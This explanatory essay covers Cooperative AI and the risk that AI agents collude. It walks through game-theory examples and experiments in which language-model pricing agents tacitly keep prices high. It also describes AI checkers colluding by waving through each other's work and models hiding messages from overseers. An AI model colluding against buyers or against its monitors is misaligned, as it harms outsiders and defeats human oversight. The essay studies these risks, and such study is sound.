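# Promoting cooperation among AI systems while warning governments about collusion

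## What cooperation and collusion mean among AI systems

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. A group of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, named the field in 2020. People in the field want AI systems to be good at working together, but some also warn governments that these systems may collude, or work together in ways that harm others. Both messages concern AI systems acting jointly, so how compatible they are depends a good deal on what "cooperation" and "collusion" mean.

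### AI agents and multi-agent systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps with little human direction. One example is a program that is told to restock an office, then looks up suppliers, writes to them, compares their offers and places an order. A chatbot that answers one question and stops isn't really an agent, though *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that the line is not sharp. The report uses the word "principal" for whoever an agent acts for, such as a person, a company or a ministry.

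A multi-agent system is a setting in which several AI agents act and respond to one another. The agents may have different owners and purposes, and their interaction may be unplanned. Hammond and colleagues mention an early, harmless case from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Each program would probably have passed a test on its own. Researchers use the term multi-agent risk for risks that arise from how AI agents interact and that may not show when a developer tests each agent alone.

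In early 2025, when the report came out, groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. Such groups were rare, and developers still tested their systems in isolation.

### The field and its foundation

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) wrote the founding text, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They complained that AI research had mostly tried to make individual systems clever. Its celebrated results came in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have nothing to cooperate about. To check their impression, they sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. When machine-learning papers cited work on several interacting agents, about 10 to 15 per cent of those citations went to studies of pure conflict, compared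 with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They acknowledged that the keywords were a rough proxy, and even 15 per cent is a minority, so the count shows only a tilt towards studying conflict.

They proposed working on situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but have trouble doing so. They sorted the skills involved into four groups, most of which apply to one of their examples, a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. The car must work out what the other drivers intend (understanding) and signal its own plans (communication). It may also have to assure the driver who makes room that it will move along and not stay in that driver's lane (commitment). The fourth group, institutions, covers the rules and arrangements around all the drivers, such as a well-designed congestion charge. The field calls these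 skills, taken together, cooperative competence.

Cooperative AI, as its founders scoped it, takes agents' preferences as given and studies how the agents can better satisfy them. Making an AI system want what its principal intends is the job of a neighbouring field, AI alignment. Hammond and colleagues similarly use "welfare" to mean how far the members of a group achieve their objectives, whatever those are, rather than their wellbeing. In this literature, then, cooperation means acting together in a way that leaves the participants better off by their own goals. This definition matters for collusion because it leaves out people who are affected by the agents' conduct but have no part in it, such as buyers, rivals and the public. The founders recognised this and listed exclusion and collusion among the field's possible harms.

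The Cooperative AI Foundation followed within months. It says it was announced in a commentary in the journal *Nature* on 4 May 2021. It started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page. The foundation is a British charity of modest size, with income of £2.37 million and spending of £1.73 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* page. It makes grants, runs workshops and seminars, and employs a policy manager.

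The Cooperative AI Foundation has two legal purposes, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry. One is research on "cooperative intelligence", meaning methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation with other AI systems or with humans. The other is to protect the public by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. Like the founders' definition of cooperation, this definition of cooperative intelligence doesn't mention effects on outsiders. The foundation's mission statement does include them. It says the foundation wants to improve cooperative intelligence "for the benefit of all", because some advances in the field may not be good for everyone.

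The people overlap too. Dafoe is a trustee of the Foundation, and its research director, Lewis Hammond, is the lead author of the 2025 report on risks. Hughes, Leibo and Larson, three of the founding paper's eight authors, also worked on that report, though according to a note in it, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim.

Dafoe and colleagues asked for a technically precise scope because they feared the field's name would come to cover a loose collection of ideas. The scope is still somewhat vague. In April 2024 a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff wrote, in *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, that people in the field had not agreed on a single definition. According to a comment under the post, researchers often count the study of collusion as part of the field, and the Foundation had made detecting and preventing collusion a priority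 for grants. The Foundation's current course takes a broad view of the field, and *What is Cooperative AI?* includes both the risks of interacting AI agents and the hope of better human cooperation.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2025 report classifies the ways a multi-agent system can fail, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* announcement offers this classification to policymakers as a basis for their work. The classification is easiest to follow as the series of questions in Hammond (2023), an earlier talk with the same title as the report. The first question is whether we want the agents to cooperate. If we do, as is often the case, the next is whether they have the same goal. Failure to work together is called miscoordination if they have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. If we don't want the agents to cooperate, the risk is collusion, which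 means that they cooperate anyway.

Agents have "the same goal" only if they rank all outcomes identically, as members of a team would if they cared only about the team's result. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win are rivals. Agents with the same goal can still miscoordinate, as Hammond and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model was following a good convention. The models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, and the researchers expect this kind of failure to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

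Conflict arises in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Most dealings between people are like this, whether in a family or a street market. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* explains that the field concentrates on these settings partly because companies already have commercial reasons to make AI agents work well where everyone wants the same thing. The report uses "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome in such a setting where a different outcome would have made one agent better off and none worse off. Overfishing a lake counts, and so does a lawsuit. The report describes GovSim, a 2024 test in which Piatti and colleagues gave 15 language models shared resources to manage, including a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are several generations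 behind today's, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. However, Hammond and colleagues suggest that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because they stem from the agents' incentives.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, in which agents work together at the expense of outsiders or against the intentions of the people responsible for them. The typical harm to outsiders occurs in markets, where buyers depend on sellers competing. Collusion against people's intentions can look nothing like a cartel. For example, several AI safety methods have one system check or challenge another. If the checker starts approving the other's work without proper scrutiny, the two are colluding, even if their goals never conflicted and no third party has lost money yet.

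The classification depends heavily on whether we want the agents to cooperate, but it has no procedure for deciding this. The report gives markets and training exercises that pit one system against another as examples of settings where people want competition. It doesn't specify who "we" are or how we would know whether we want cooperation.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Economists and lawyers usually divide collusion by whether the parties communicate. In explicit collusion they do, as when two managers agree on a price over the telephone. Tacit collusion arises without any message or agreement. Each seller watches the other's prices, finds that the other soon responds to a price cut with its own, and stops cutting.

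Software can also collude tacitly. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report a study by Assad and colleagues of the effect on margins, the gap between the pump price and the regional wholesale price. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets where a station had some competitor. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs learned to collude. They infer this from prices, as is usual with tacit collusion, because there is no agreement to find.

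The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not work well for AI agents. Two language models can hide a message in ordinary-looking text, so that an overseer who reads every word still misses it. They may also coordinate without communicating at the time, because they share an origin such as the same underlying model. It is also hard to say that a simple trading program intended anything, and existing law may not cover what it does.

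### Two sellers and two fishing fleets

A small example with invented numbers shows the trouble with the words "cooperation" and "collusion". Two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Ten buyers each want one unit and value it at 10. Each seller can charge 8 or 5. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both sellers charge 8, each sells five units and earns 40. If both charge 5, each earns 25. If one charges 5 and the other charges 8, the cheaper seller sells all ten units and earns 50, and the other earns nothing. A buyer's surplus, which is what the unit is worth to the buyer minus the price, is 2 at the high price and 5 at the low one.

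| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers together | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 8 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| A charges 5, B charges 8 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| A charges 8, B charges 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both charge 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

If B charges 8, A earns 50 by charging 5 and 40 by charging 8. If B charges 5, A earns 25 by charging 5 and nothing by charging 8. A therefore does better at 5 whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both charge 5 and earn 25, although both would have preferred the 40 they would each have earned at 8. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma because of the order of the four payoffs, 50 > 40 > 25 > 0. A seller earns the most by undercutting alone, less when both hold the price, less still when both undercut, and the least by holding the price alone.

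Now let the sellers solve their dilemma and both hold the price at 8. By the field's definition they have cooperated, and they gain 30 between them (80 instead of 50). The buyers' surplus falls from 50 to 20. Every unit that the sellers gained came from the buyers. Dafoe and colleagues had noticed the general pattern in 2020: pure conflict is almost confined to games with two players, since a third player will usually give some pair a reason to cooperate, "if only against the third player". The total in the last column never moves, because all ten buyers still buy at 8. Someone who counted each unit of money alike would see no loss at all, only a transfer. (In most real markets the higher price would also drive some buyers away, and then the total would shrink.)

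Sellers can keep the high price without communicating if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each follows the rule "charge 8 until the other charges 5, then charge 5 for good". A seller who undercuts gains 10 on that day and loses 15 on every later day. If *p* is the chance that another day follows each one, the expected later loss is 15*p*/(1 − *p*), which exceeds the gain of 10 when *p* is above 0.4. This is tacit collusion, since each seller only needs to see the other's price. A pair of learning programs won't necessarily arrive at the high price, however, because charging 5 every day is also stable.

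The same numbers can describe a different case, in which A and B are fishing fleets that share one stock of fish. Each can hold back or fish hard. If both hold back, the stock recovers and each fleet earns 40. If both fish hard, they deplete the stock and earn 25 each. If only one fishes hard, it earns 50 and the other earns nothing. A town down the coast depends on the same waters for tourism and fish processing. In this example, the healthy stock is worth 50 to the town and the depleted one 20.

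| Fishing | Fleet A | Fleet B | Town | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 | 50 | 130 |
| A fishes hard, B holds back | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| A holds back, B fishes hard | 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Both fish hard | 25 | 25 | 20 | 70 |

The payoffs for the fleets match those for the sellers in every cell, so both games are the same Prisoner's Dilemma. The rule that held the price at 8 will also hold the catch down, and it starts to work at the same value of *p*. An AI agent that saw only the payoffs of A and B could not tell whether they were sellers or fleets. Yet joint restraint leaves the buyers 30 worse off and the town 30 better off. Whether cooperation is welcome therefore can't be judged from the players alone, but it can be judged from the payoffs to outsiders, at least in examples this simple. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, another unit of its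 course, says that "there is not really any clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion".

In real fisheries, one agreement can help some outsiders and hurt others. A catch limit protects the fish stock but may also raise the price of fish. *Conservation Through Collusion* (Adler, 2004) describes how, from the 1930s on, American fishing unions and cooperatives faced antitrust prosecution for setting prices or restricting output, even where the arrangement served conservation. *Antitrust and the Commons* (1998) recounts a case in which the law treated the meetings of a boat owners' price committee as a conspiracy and did not accept wanting to save the stock as a defense. Both papers criticize antitrust law on this point, but the conservation benefit is uncertain. The Cato Institute's *Conservation Cartels*, which is sympathetic to such arrangements, acknowledges that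 the sardine fishery off Monterey, California, might have collapsed even if the courts had left its association alone. Judging such cases requires deciding which outsiders' interests to consider and how much weight to give them.

### The difficulty for an adviser

An adviser can consistently recommend that a government fund research on AI agents that keep their commitments and also watch for collusion. But agents that have learned to keep to a catch limit and respond to breaches of it have also learned most of what two sellers' agents need to hold a price at 8. Because the columns are identical, an inspector with a full record of the agents' payoffs and moves could not tell from it whether the government should welcome the arrangement. The inspector would have to find out who is outside the arrangement, how it affects them, and whether the people responsible meant the agents to compete.

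Officials don't necessarily confuse cooperation with collusion. Competition authorities have long dealt with cases like that of the sellers in the example, and an official may find it natural that joint action is welcome in a fishery and forbidden in a shop. Only evidence can show how officials have interpreted the advice. But even an official who fully understands the distinction faces a difficulty, because "AI agents that cooperate well" describes the agents, and the government needs to know how their cooperation affects the buyers and the town.

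## The case for building AI systems that cooperate well

Much AI safety research tries to make each AI system do what its principal wants. Advocates of Cooperative AI think the world could succeed at this and still do badly. Allan Dafoe, the lead author of the field's founding paper and now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made the argument in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He asked listeners to suppose that every great power had AI systems aligned with its own interests. The powers would still be in conflict, and their systems would pursue that conflict for them. Wars, nuclear brinkmanship and poor preparation for pandemics all come from failures to coordinate, and they can happen even if every AI system does what its principal wants.

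Dafoe also argued that good coordination could partly make up for poor alignment. If developers had solved 90 per cent of the alignment problem and knew how far they could trust their systems, a well-coordinated world could agree to use them only within those limits. He called this a strong claim. It depends on people knowing those limits, which is also a hard research problem.

### How nearly aligned agents can fail together

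*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which two agents want almost exactly what people want and still produce the worst possible result. Each agent supplies half of a service and chooses the quality of its half, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if its own half is worse, 2 if the halves are equal, and 0 if its own half is better.

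If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other gets 6. The other agent can then get 9 by dropping to 5, compared with 8 for matching the 6. The same reasoning applies at every level down to zero, where each agent gets 2. Neither can gain by raising its quality alone, since the service would stay at zero and the agent would lose its bonus. Both choosing zero is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

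Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels makes the agents' goals as close to people's as one likes, so the example doesn't depend on the bonus of 4 being large relative to the top quality of 7. A designer who noticed the problem could remove the bonus, so the example shows only that checking each agent's goals separately doesn't guarantee a good joint result.

Advocates hope that AI systems can escape such traps in ways people can't. For instance, one program can read another's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Each earlier simulation then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Neither owner could do better by submitting a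 different program.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people often bargain badly because they are afraid to reveal what they would settle for. Two people could instead let their AI delegates negotiate inside a closed system that reports only a proposed deal or that no deal was found. He also mentioned the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree about a policy. Its developers reported that it did this better than the human mediators they hired. The most ambitious idea, which Dafoe credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that two rival AI systems could jointly build a third, check that neither side had rigged it, and let it decide between them, though nobody knows yet how to do the checking.

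### Whether cooperation would come anyway

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, wasn't convinced at first that this needed a research field. He argued that companies already have a reason to fix the problem, because an agent that can't cooperate is bad at its job. Dafoe largely agreed that some cooperative skill would develop by default, but he wants it to arrive early relative to the agents' other abilities, as one would want seatbelts before fast cars.

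Some people believe what Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". They expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) to be so good at cooperating that it would solve the world's coordination problems as a by-product, leaving little point in working on them now. Dafoe doubts this because AI systems may be harder to understand than people, who share a biology and much of a culture and want a fairly narrow range of things. An AI system might have stranger goals, such as being willing to stake everything it has on a coin toss. It might also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, so even opening its internals to inspection wouldn't prove it trustworthy.

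*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, the best-known test of whether language models cooperate by default. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, the catches become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, forever. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and the next month starts with 80. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

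A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 per cent). Most of the others never succeeded, and several typically exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3 per cent when a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined after three months.

The details fit the founders' list of cooperative skills fairly well. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents kept the resource going longer (a correlation of 0.83). But Piatti and colleagues blamed most failures on something more basic, namely that the models didn't work out the long-term effects of what they took. The models improved significantly when asked to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

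These results are from 2024. A search found no score for a leading 2026 model on the unmodified test, but some later models have done far better in a variant of it. In the first game of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small GPT-5.4 models succeeded in all five runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in four. The same GPT-5.4 models scored zero in other games in that study. Newer models can therefore probably do better than the 2024 figure suggests, but success in one game doesn't seem to carry over reliably to others. The improvement is also what we would expect from Wiblin's objection. If the models failed because they couldn't think ahead, general progress would fix much of the problem without a field devoted to it.

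Other experiments support Dafoe's view. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering contributed less to a common pot than ordinary models did, and concluded that cooperation is "not a natural byproduct" of capability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some capable models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used words like "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. Newer reasoning models seem better at choosing whom to cooperate with. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, mean cooperation was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones.

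In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 standard games. The models were similar at coordinating and at reasoning about opponents, but they cooperated at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Across generations of OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 to 56.8. The company that trained a model predicted its cooperativeness better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperativeness therefore seems to depend much more on training choices than on capability, which gives the advocates a fair reply to Wiblin. If companies' training choices can change cooperation this much in either direction without anyone announcing it, studying it deliberately seems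 worthwhile.

### Skill and niceness

Most of these experiments measure how often models cooperate, which isn't quite what Dafoe wants to improve. He distinguishes cooperative skill from a cooperative disposition, or niceness. Chatbots are already nice to their users. A person who sends an agent to negotiate a deal doesn't want it to be nice to the other side, however. They want it to represent them faithfully and still find the deals that leave both sides better off. A low cooperation rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma might mean that a model lacks skill, or only that it is looking after its own side. (The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* don't have this excuse, since they had a shared objective and understood it.)

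In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wanted researchers to build agents that are disposed to cooperate, help strangers and take an interest in others achieving their goals. They also hoped that cooperating AI systems would "collectively domesticate egoistic or misaligned AIs", much as a community deals with a bully. In rough ratings of AI safety problems, they gave Cooperative AI the highest mark for importance and neglectedness and the lowest for tractability.

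If developers succeed in building cooperative agents, the risk of collusion will depend on which kind they build. A nice agent might refuse to join a scheme that harms outsiders, but a skilled and faithful one will join if its principal would profit, unless something else restrains it. Collusion is therefore a bigger worry with Dafoe's version, the skilled and faithful agent. That version is probably also the more realistic one for commerce, because few companies will pay for an agent that gives away their money.

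### Exclusion, collusion and coercion

The founders' statement for the 2020 workshop, which they circulated to possible co-organisers from 4 June and published on 1 September, already named exclusion, collusion and coercion as possible downsides of cooperative skills. That was more than four years before the 2025 report presented multi-agent risk to governments, so the warning can't have been an afterthought added for officials.

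Dafoe and colleagues devoted a section of the founding paper to these harms. Exclusion means that agents who cooperate leave others worse off. They gave the example of criminals, who have benefited from cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and the reputation systems that let strangers there trust one another. They described collusion as cooperation that undermines useful competition. Examples include students sharing answers in an exam, journal referees taking payment for a kind review, and companies coordinating their prices. They also cited work suggesting that pricing algorithms might make tacit collusion more likely.

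Coercion means getting something from others through threats or force, and it clearly draws on some of the same skills as cooperation. Understanding what others want helps an agent find a deal or a weak spot. An agent that learns to make others believe its honest messages has learned much of what it needs to deceive them. If it can make binding promises, it can also make credible threats.

Separating the good from the bad is even harder because cooperation often relies on some coercion. A contract works partly because each party accepts punishment for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues added that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill. The obvious way to teach AI agents to cooperate might therefore be to have them compete in teams, but that would also teach them to fight.

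### The hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial

The founders still wanted to go ahead because of what they called the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which holds that large, widespread gains in cooperative competence tend to make the world better off on balance. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it is "probably true", and that he and his colleagues call it a hypothesis because it deserves scrutiny. The founding paper supports it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

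The simplest argument is that cooperation, by definition, makes the participants better off. Harm to outsiders is a second-order effect, and Dafoe and colleagues thought it plausible that the direct gains would often outweigh it if many parties became skilled at cooperating. But this harm can be large. In the example of the two sellers, the buyers lost as much as the sellers gained. The argument therefore depends mostly on the skill being widespread. Buyers who can also cooperate can defend themselves by agreeing to buy as a group and refusing the high price.

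AI could easily break this condition. Agents might become very good at cooperating with one another while people stay as they are, unable to negotiate in milliseconds or prove what they will do by showing their source code. Dafoe himself said that humans might "get left behind as trading partners and as decision makers". Wiblin offered factory farming as a precedent. People have become much better at cooperating over the industrial era, yet some argue that the suffering of animals in factory farms outweighs everything that people have gained. He thought this case unusual because pigs and cows can't negotiate at all. People can, and many may have AI agents to negotiate for them. How well the argument holds up will then depend on whether those agents are as capable as the ones they negotiate with, and whether they really work for the people they represent.

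Another argument is that if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains should mostly cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard have the same odds as before. Gains in cooperation add up. The argument assumes that the two sides improve at about the same rate. Dafoe and colleagues also conceded that it works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they relied on deterrence, and they observed that nuclear weapons haven't led to more destruction because leaders have been careful with them.

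In his 2025 interview, however, Dafoe said that the gambles American and Soviet leaders took with nuclear weapons had arguably imposed more expected harm on humanity than the world wars. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about what happened and the later one is about what might have happened. But someone deciding whether to spread a new capability needs to know the expected harm. If Dafoe's later estimate is right, nuclear weapons are a poor example of coercive skills cancelling out.

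The cancelling argument also doesn't cover collusion. If bakers and dairies both learn to keep their prices up, a household pays more for bread and more for milk. These losses don't cancel unless the household gains bargaining power of its own, so the outcome still depends on who has the skill.

The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to prevail over smaller parasitic or rival ones. Single cells combined into bodies, and animals into colonies. Tribes gave way to cities, then to states and eventually to a global economy. Dafoe and colleagues took this to suggest that better cooperative abilities will favour larger and more inclusive groups.

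Larger groups have often prevailed, but this doesn't show that their members were better off, let alone outsiders. Dafoe gave a counterexample elsewhere in the interview. The evidence suggests that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined for a long time after the agricultural revolution, although farming societies spread over most of the world. The founding paper also suggests that competition between groups drove these transitions, so the same history includes many groups that lost. Apart from the farm animals, it has few cases of a new kind of cooperator that could leave everyone else behind, which is the case people most want to know about with AI.

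None of this refutes the hypothesis. The comparison with trade, which Dafoe also used, is reasonable. A new trading partnership can hurt those who previously did business with one of the partners, yet trade as a whole seems to have benefited nearly everyone. But laws, courts and competition authorities have helped trade, and the hypothesis leaves open how much of the benefit depends on them.

Dafoe acknowledged that where safety depends on AI systems checking one another, systems that cooperate better might also be better at covering for one another. He said such collusion was probably "one of the biggest downsides" of his research programme from a safety perspective, but he gave two reasons for continuing it. He argued that researchers should investigate which parts of the field are beneficial and put that question at the top of the agenda, and that global coordination matters so much that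 a better chance of it is worth some risk. However, the importance of coordination doesn't establish that more skilled AI agents would help governments achieve it.

### Whether cooperative skill can come without collusive skill

The main objection to the programme, which comes up repeatedly in the research itself, is that there may be no way to teach AI systems to cooperate without also teaching them to collude. According to *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment on whether agents collude even when told that it is unfair to others, the capabilities that let agents solve shared tasks also create opportunities for some of them to collude against the rest. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in a footnote that AI agents shouldn't cooperate in some settings, and that many of their research questions could serve equally well for preventing cooperation.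 For example, their program that simulates and copies its opponent could help two states keep a treaty, but it could also help two sellers fix prices.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark for mechanisms that sustain cooperation, also warns that cooperating agents may disregard everyone else's interests. It recommends using the research "with caution". The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the work.

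The founders' reply was that some skills may favour cooperation over its harmful relatives. Dafoe and colleagues suggested several candidates, mostly in the form of questions for research:

- Cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. An agent can ignore them if listening doesn't pay, so they are a poor tool for exploiting it.
- Multilateral commitments, such as contracts. All the parties have to agree to them, whereas an agent can make a threat by itself.
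- Trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies what an agent has observed, all of which are more useful for telling the truth than for hiding it.

This is a good answer to the worry about threats and lies, but it does little about collusion. The founders were asking which skills favour cooperation "as opposed to coercion", and each of their candidates protects the parties to a deal from one another. A buyer gains nothing from one seller's ability to ignore another's messages. A cartel agreement is a multilateral commitment, and a mediator whom all the sellers trust is well placed to check that nobody is cheating on it. The same paper also lists reputation systems among the things that help criminals cooperate. Contracts may be a partial exception, because a court can refuse to enforce one that harms the public. But in that case the law, rather than any special skill of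 the agents, separates good cooperation from bad.

A different approach is to choose training tasks that reward the right kind of cooperation. In the original board game Diplomacy, one player can gain only at another's expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) is a variant designed to make skilled play depend on cooperation among all the players, with little use for betrayal or for deals that harm other players. This should help with collusion inside the game, but it doesn't account for harm to anyone who isn't playing. GovSim has the same limitation, since its fishing simulation includes no customers or nearby towns. A game that also scored outsiders' losses would come closer to what the field needs, although its designer would have to decide who counts as an outsider.

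A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether models that cooperate more also collude more, though one may exist. Such a test would measure the same models in settings where people welcome cooperation and in settings where they don't, and check whether the models that cooperate more in one also cooperate more in the other. A better test would train a model to cooperate and then check whether it had become more likely to fix prices. The search did find experiments that address parts of the question.

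Some studies suggest that coordination is a general skill. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used an automated process to rewrite the instructions of pricing agents over several rounds. The agents settled into steadier tacit collusion and kept it up in markets they hadn't encountered before. The paper concludes that the process discovered "general coordination principles", which is roughly what someone teaching AI systems to cooperate would also hope to find. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative group a private channel without suggesting that they collude. With many of the models, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the group, although a small advantage can also arise by chance.

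Affonso's results are harder to interpret. Models that cooperated a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand any less when bargaining over how to divide something. This suggests that cooperativeness isn't a single trait, and a willingness to collude might be separate as well. But the models saw only abstract option labels and points for two players, with no mention of outsiders. A model that cooperates 71.5 per cent of the time in such a game may or may not do so when the game is about shop prices and there are customers to consider.

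Other experiments suggest that a model can have the skill and refrain from using it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), plain-language instructions changed how far language-model agents raised their prices. Older pricing algorithms can't follow such instructions. This helps only if the owner gives the instruction, and an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to. In *PROVE* (2026), Luo, Fu and colleagues trained a model to stop approving a partner's work without the required evidence, with no detectable loss in its performance on its own tasks.

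It therefore seems more promising to teach agents when not to cooperate than to look for cooperative skills that colluders couldn't use. Luo and colleagues could train agents on a clear rule, because a program could check whether the evidence had arrived. But two sellers' agents that keep their prices at 8 break no rule that a program could check so easily.

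## The case for warning about collusion first

If two sellers' agents keep their prices high, both owners profit and neither has a reason to complain. The buyers lose, but they see only the prices and can't easily tell that competition has failed. Companies will pay for agents that work well together, so work on cooperation has plenty of sponsors, while protecting outsiders mostly falls to public authorities. This is the basic argument for telling governments about collusion before the benefits of cooperation.

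### Markets that depend on rivalry

A market protects buyers only while sellers compete for customers. Many public institutions also depend on rivalry. A ministry that invites bids for a bridge expects the builders to undercut each other, and a court expects each side's lawyers to look for weaknesses in the other's case. If AI agents take over these jobs and learn that they benefit from going easy on one another, the bids and hearings will continue as before but will no longer keep prices down or test each side's case.

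Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could reach high prices in simulated markets without exchanging messages. Those programs needed long training, whereas language models can start setting prices in an unfamiliar market as soon as someone writes them a prompt.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes an experiment in which two such agents competed to sell the same product, which cost each of them $1 to make. Both ran on a freely available DeepSeek reasoning model. In every round the agents set their prices at the same time, then learned how much they had sold and what the rival had charged. Each could see the last 100 rounds and the plan it had written for itself in the previous round. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit over time, with a dollar in the next round worth 95 cents now. The agents weren't told how demand depended on price,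 and they couldn't send each other messages.

The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was $1.47. One company that owned both sellers would have charged the monopoly price of about $1.92. The agents settled on a common price in all ten runs, after an average of 195 rounds. That price averaged $1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price and nearly three-quarters of the way from there to the monopoly price.

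When the researchers told both agents to care only about the current round, the price settled at $1.47. So the agents could compete, and they charged high prices only when they had future profits to protect. The discount has the same role as *p* in the example of the two sellers, because the more the future counts, the more a seller loses by starting a price war. One agent gave "avoiding a potential price war" as a reason for charging $1.79. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but some evidence suggests that such worries matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that Fish and colleagues planted concern about price wars in the notes of agents running on GPT-4, and that the agents then charged more.

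Some changes to the experiment brought the high prices down. They fell to 10 per cent above the competitive level when only one agent took the future into account, and to 7 per cent when only one had access to its rival's past prices. Three sellers reached an even higher price than two ($2.00), but five never settled on one and ended only 3 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly helped buyers, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Real markets are often more varied than the basic experiment, which is reassuring, but they could become less varied if many sellers bought the same pricing agent and gave it the same goal.

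In this experiment, a seller with a slightly higher price kept some of its customers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, where the cheaper seller wins every sale, as in the example with ten buyers. Ordinary learning programs usually end up competing hard there. Excluding one unusual type of program, 20 of 21 pairings finished at competitive prices. Whether pairs of language-model agents kept prices high depended on how the researchers had set them up. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price each round kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose a spread of prices to draw from at random, drifted down towards the competitive level.

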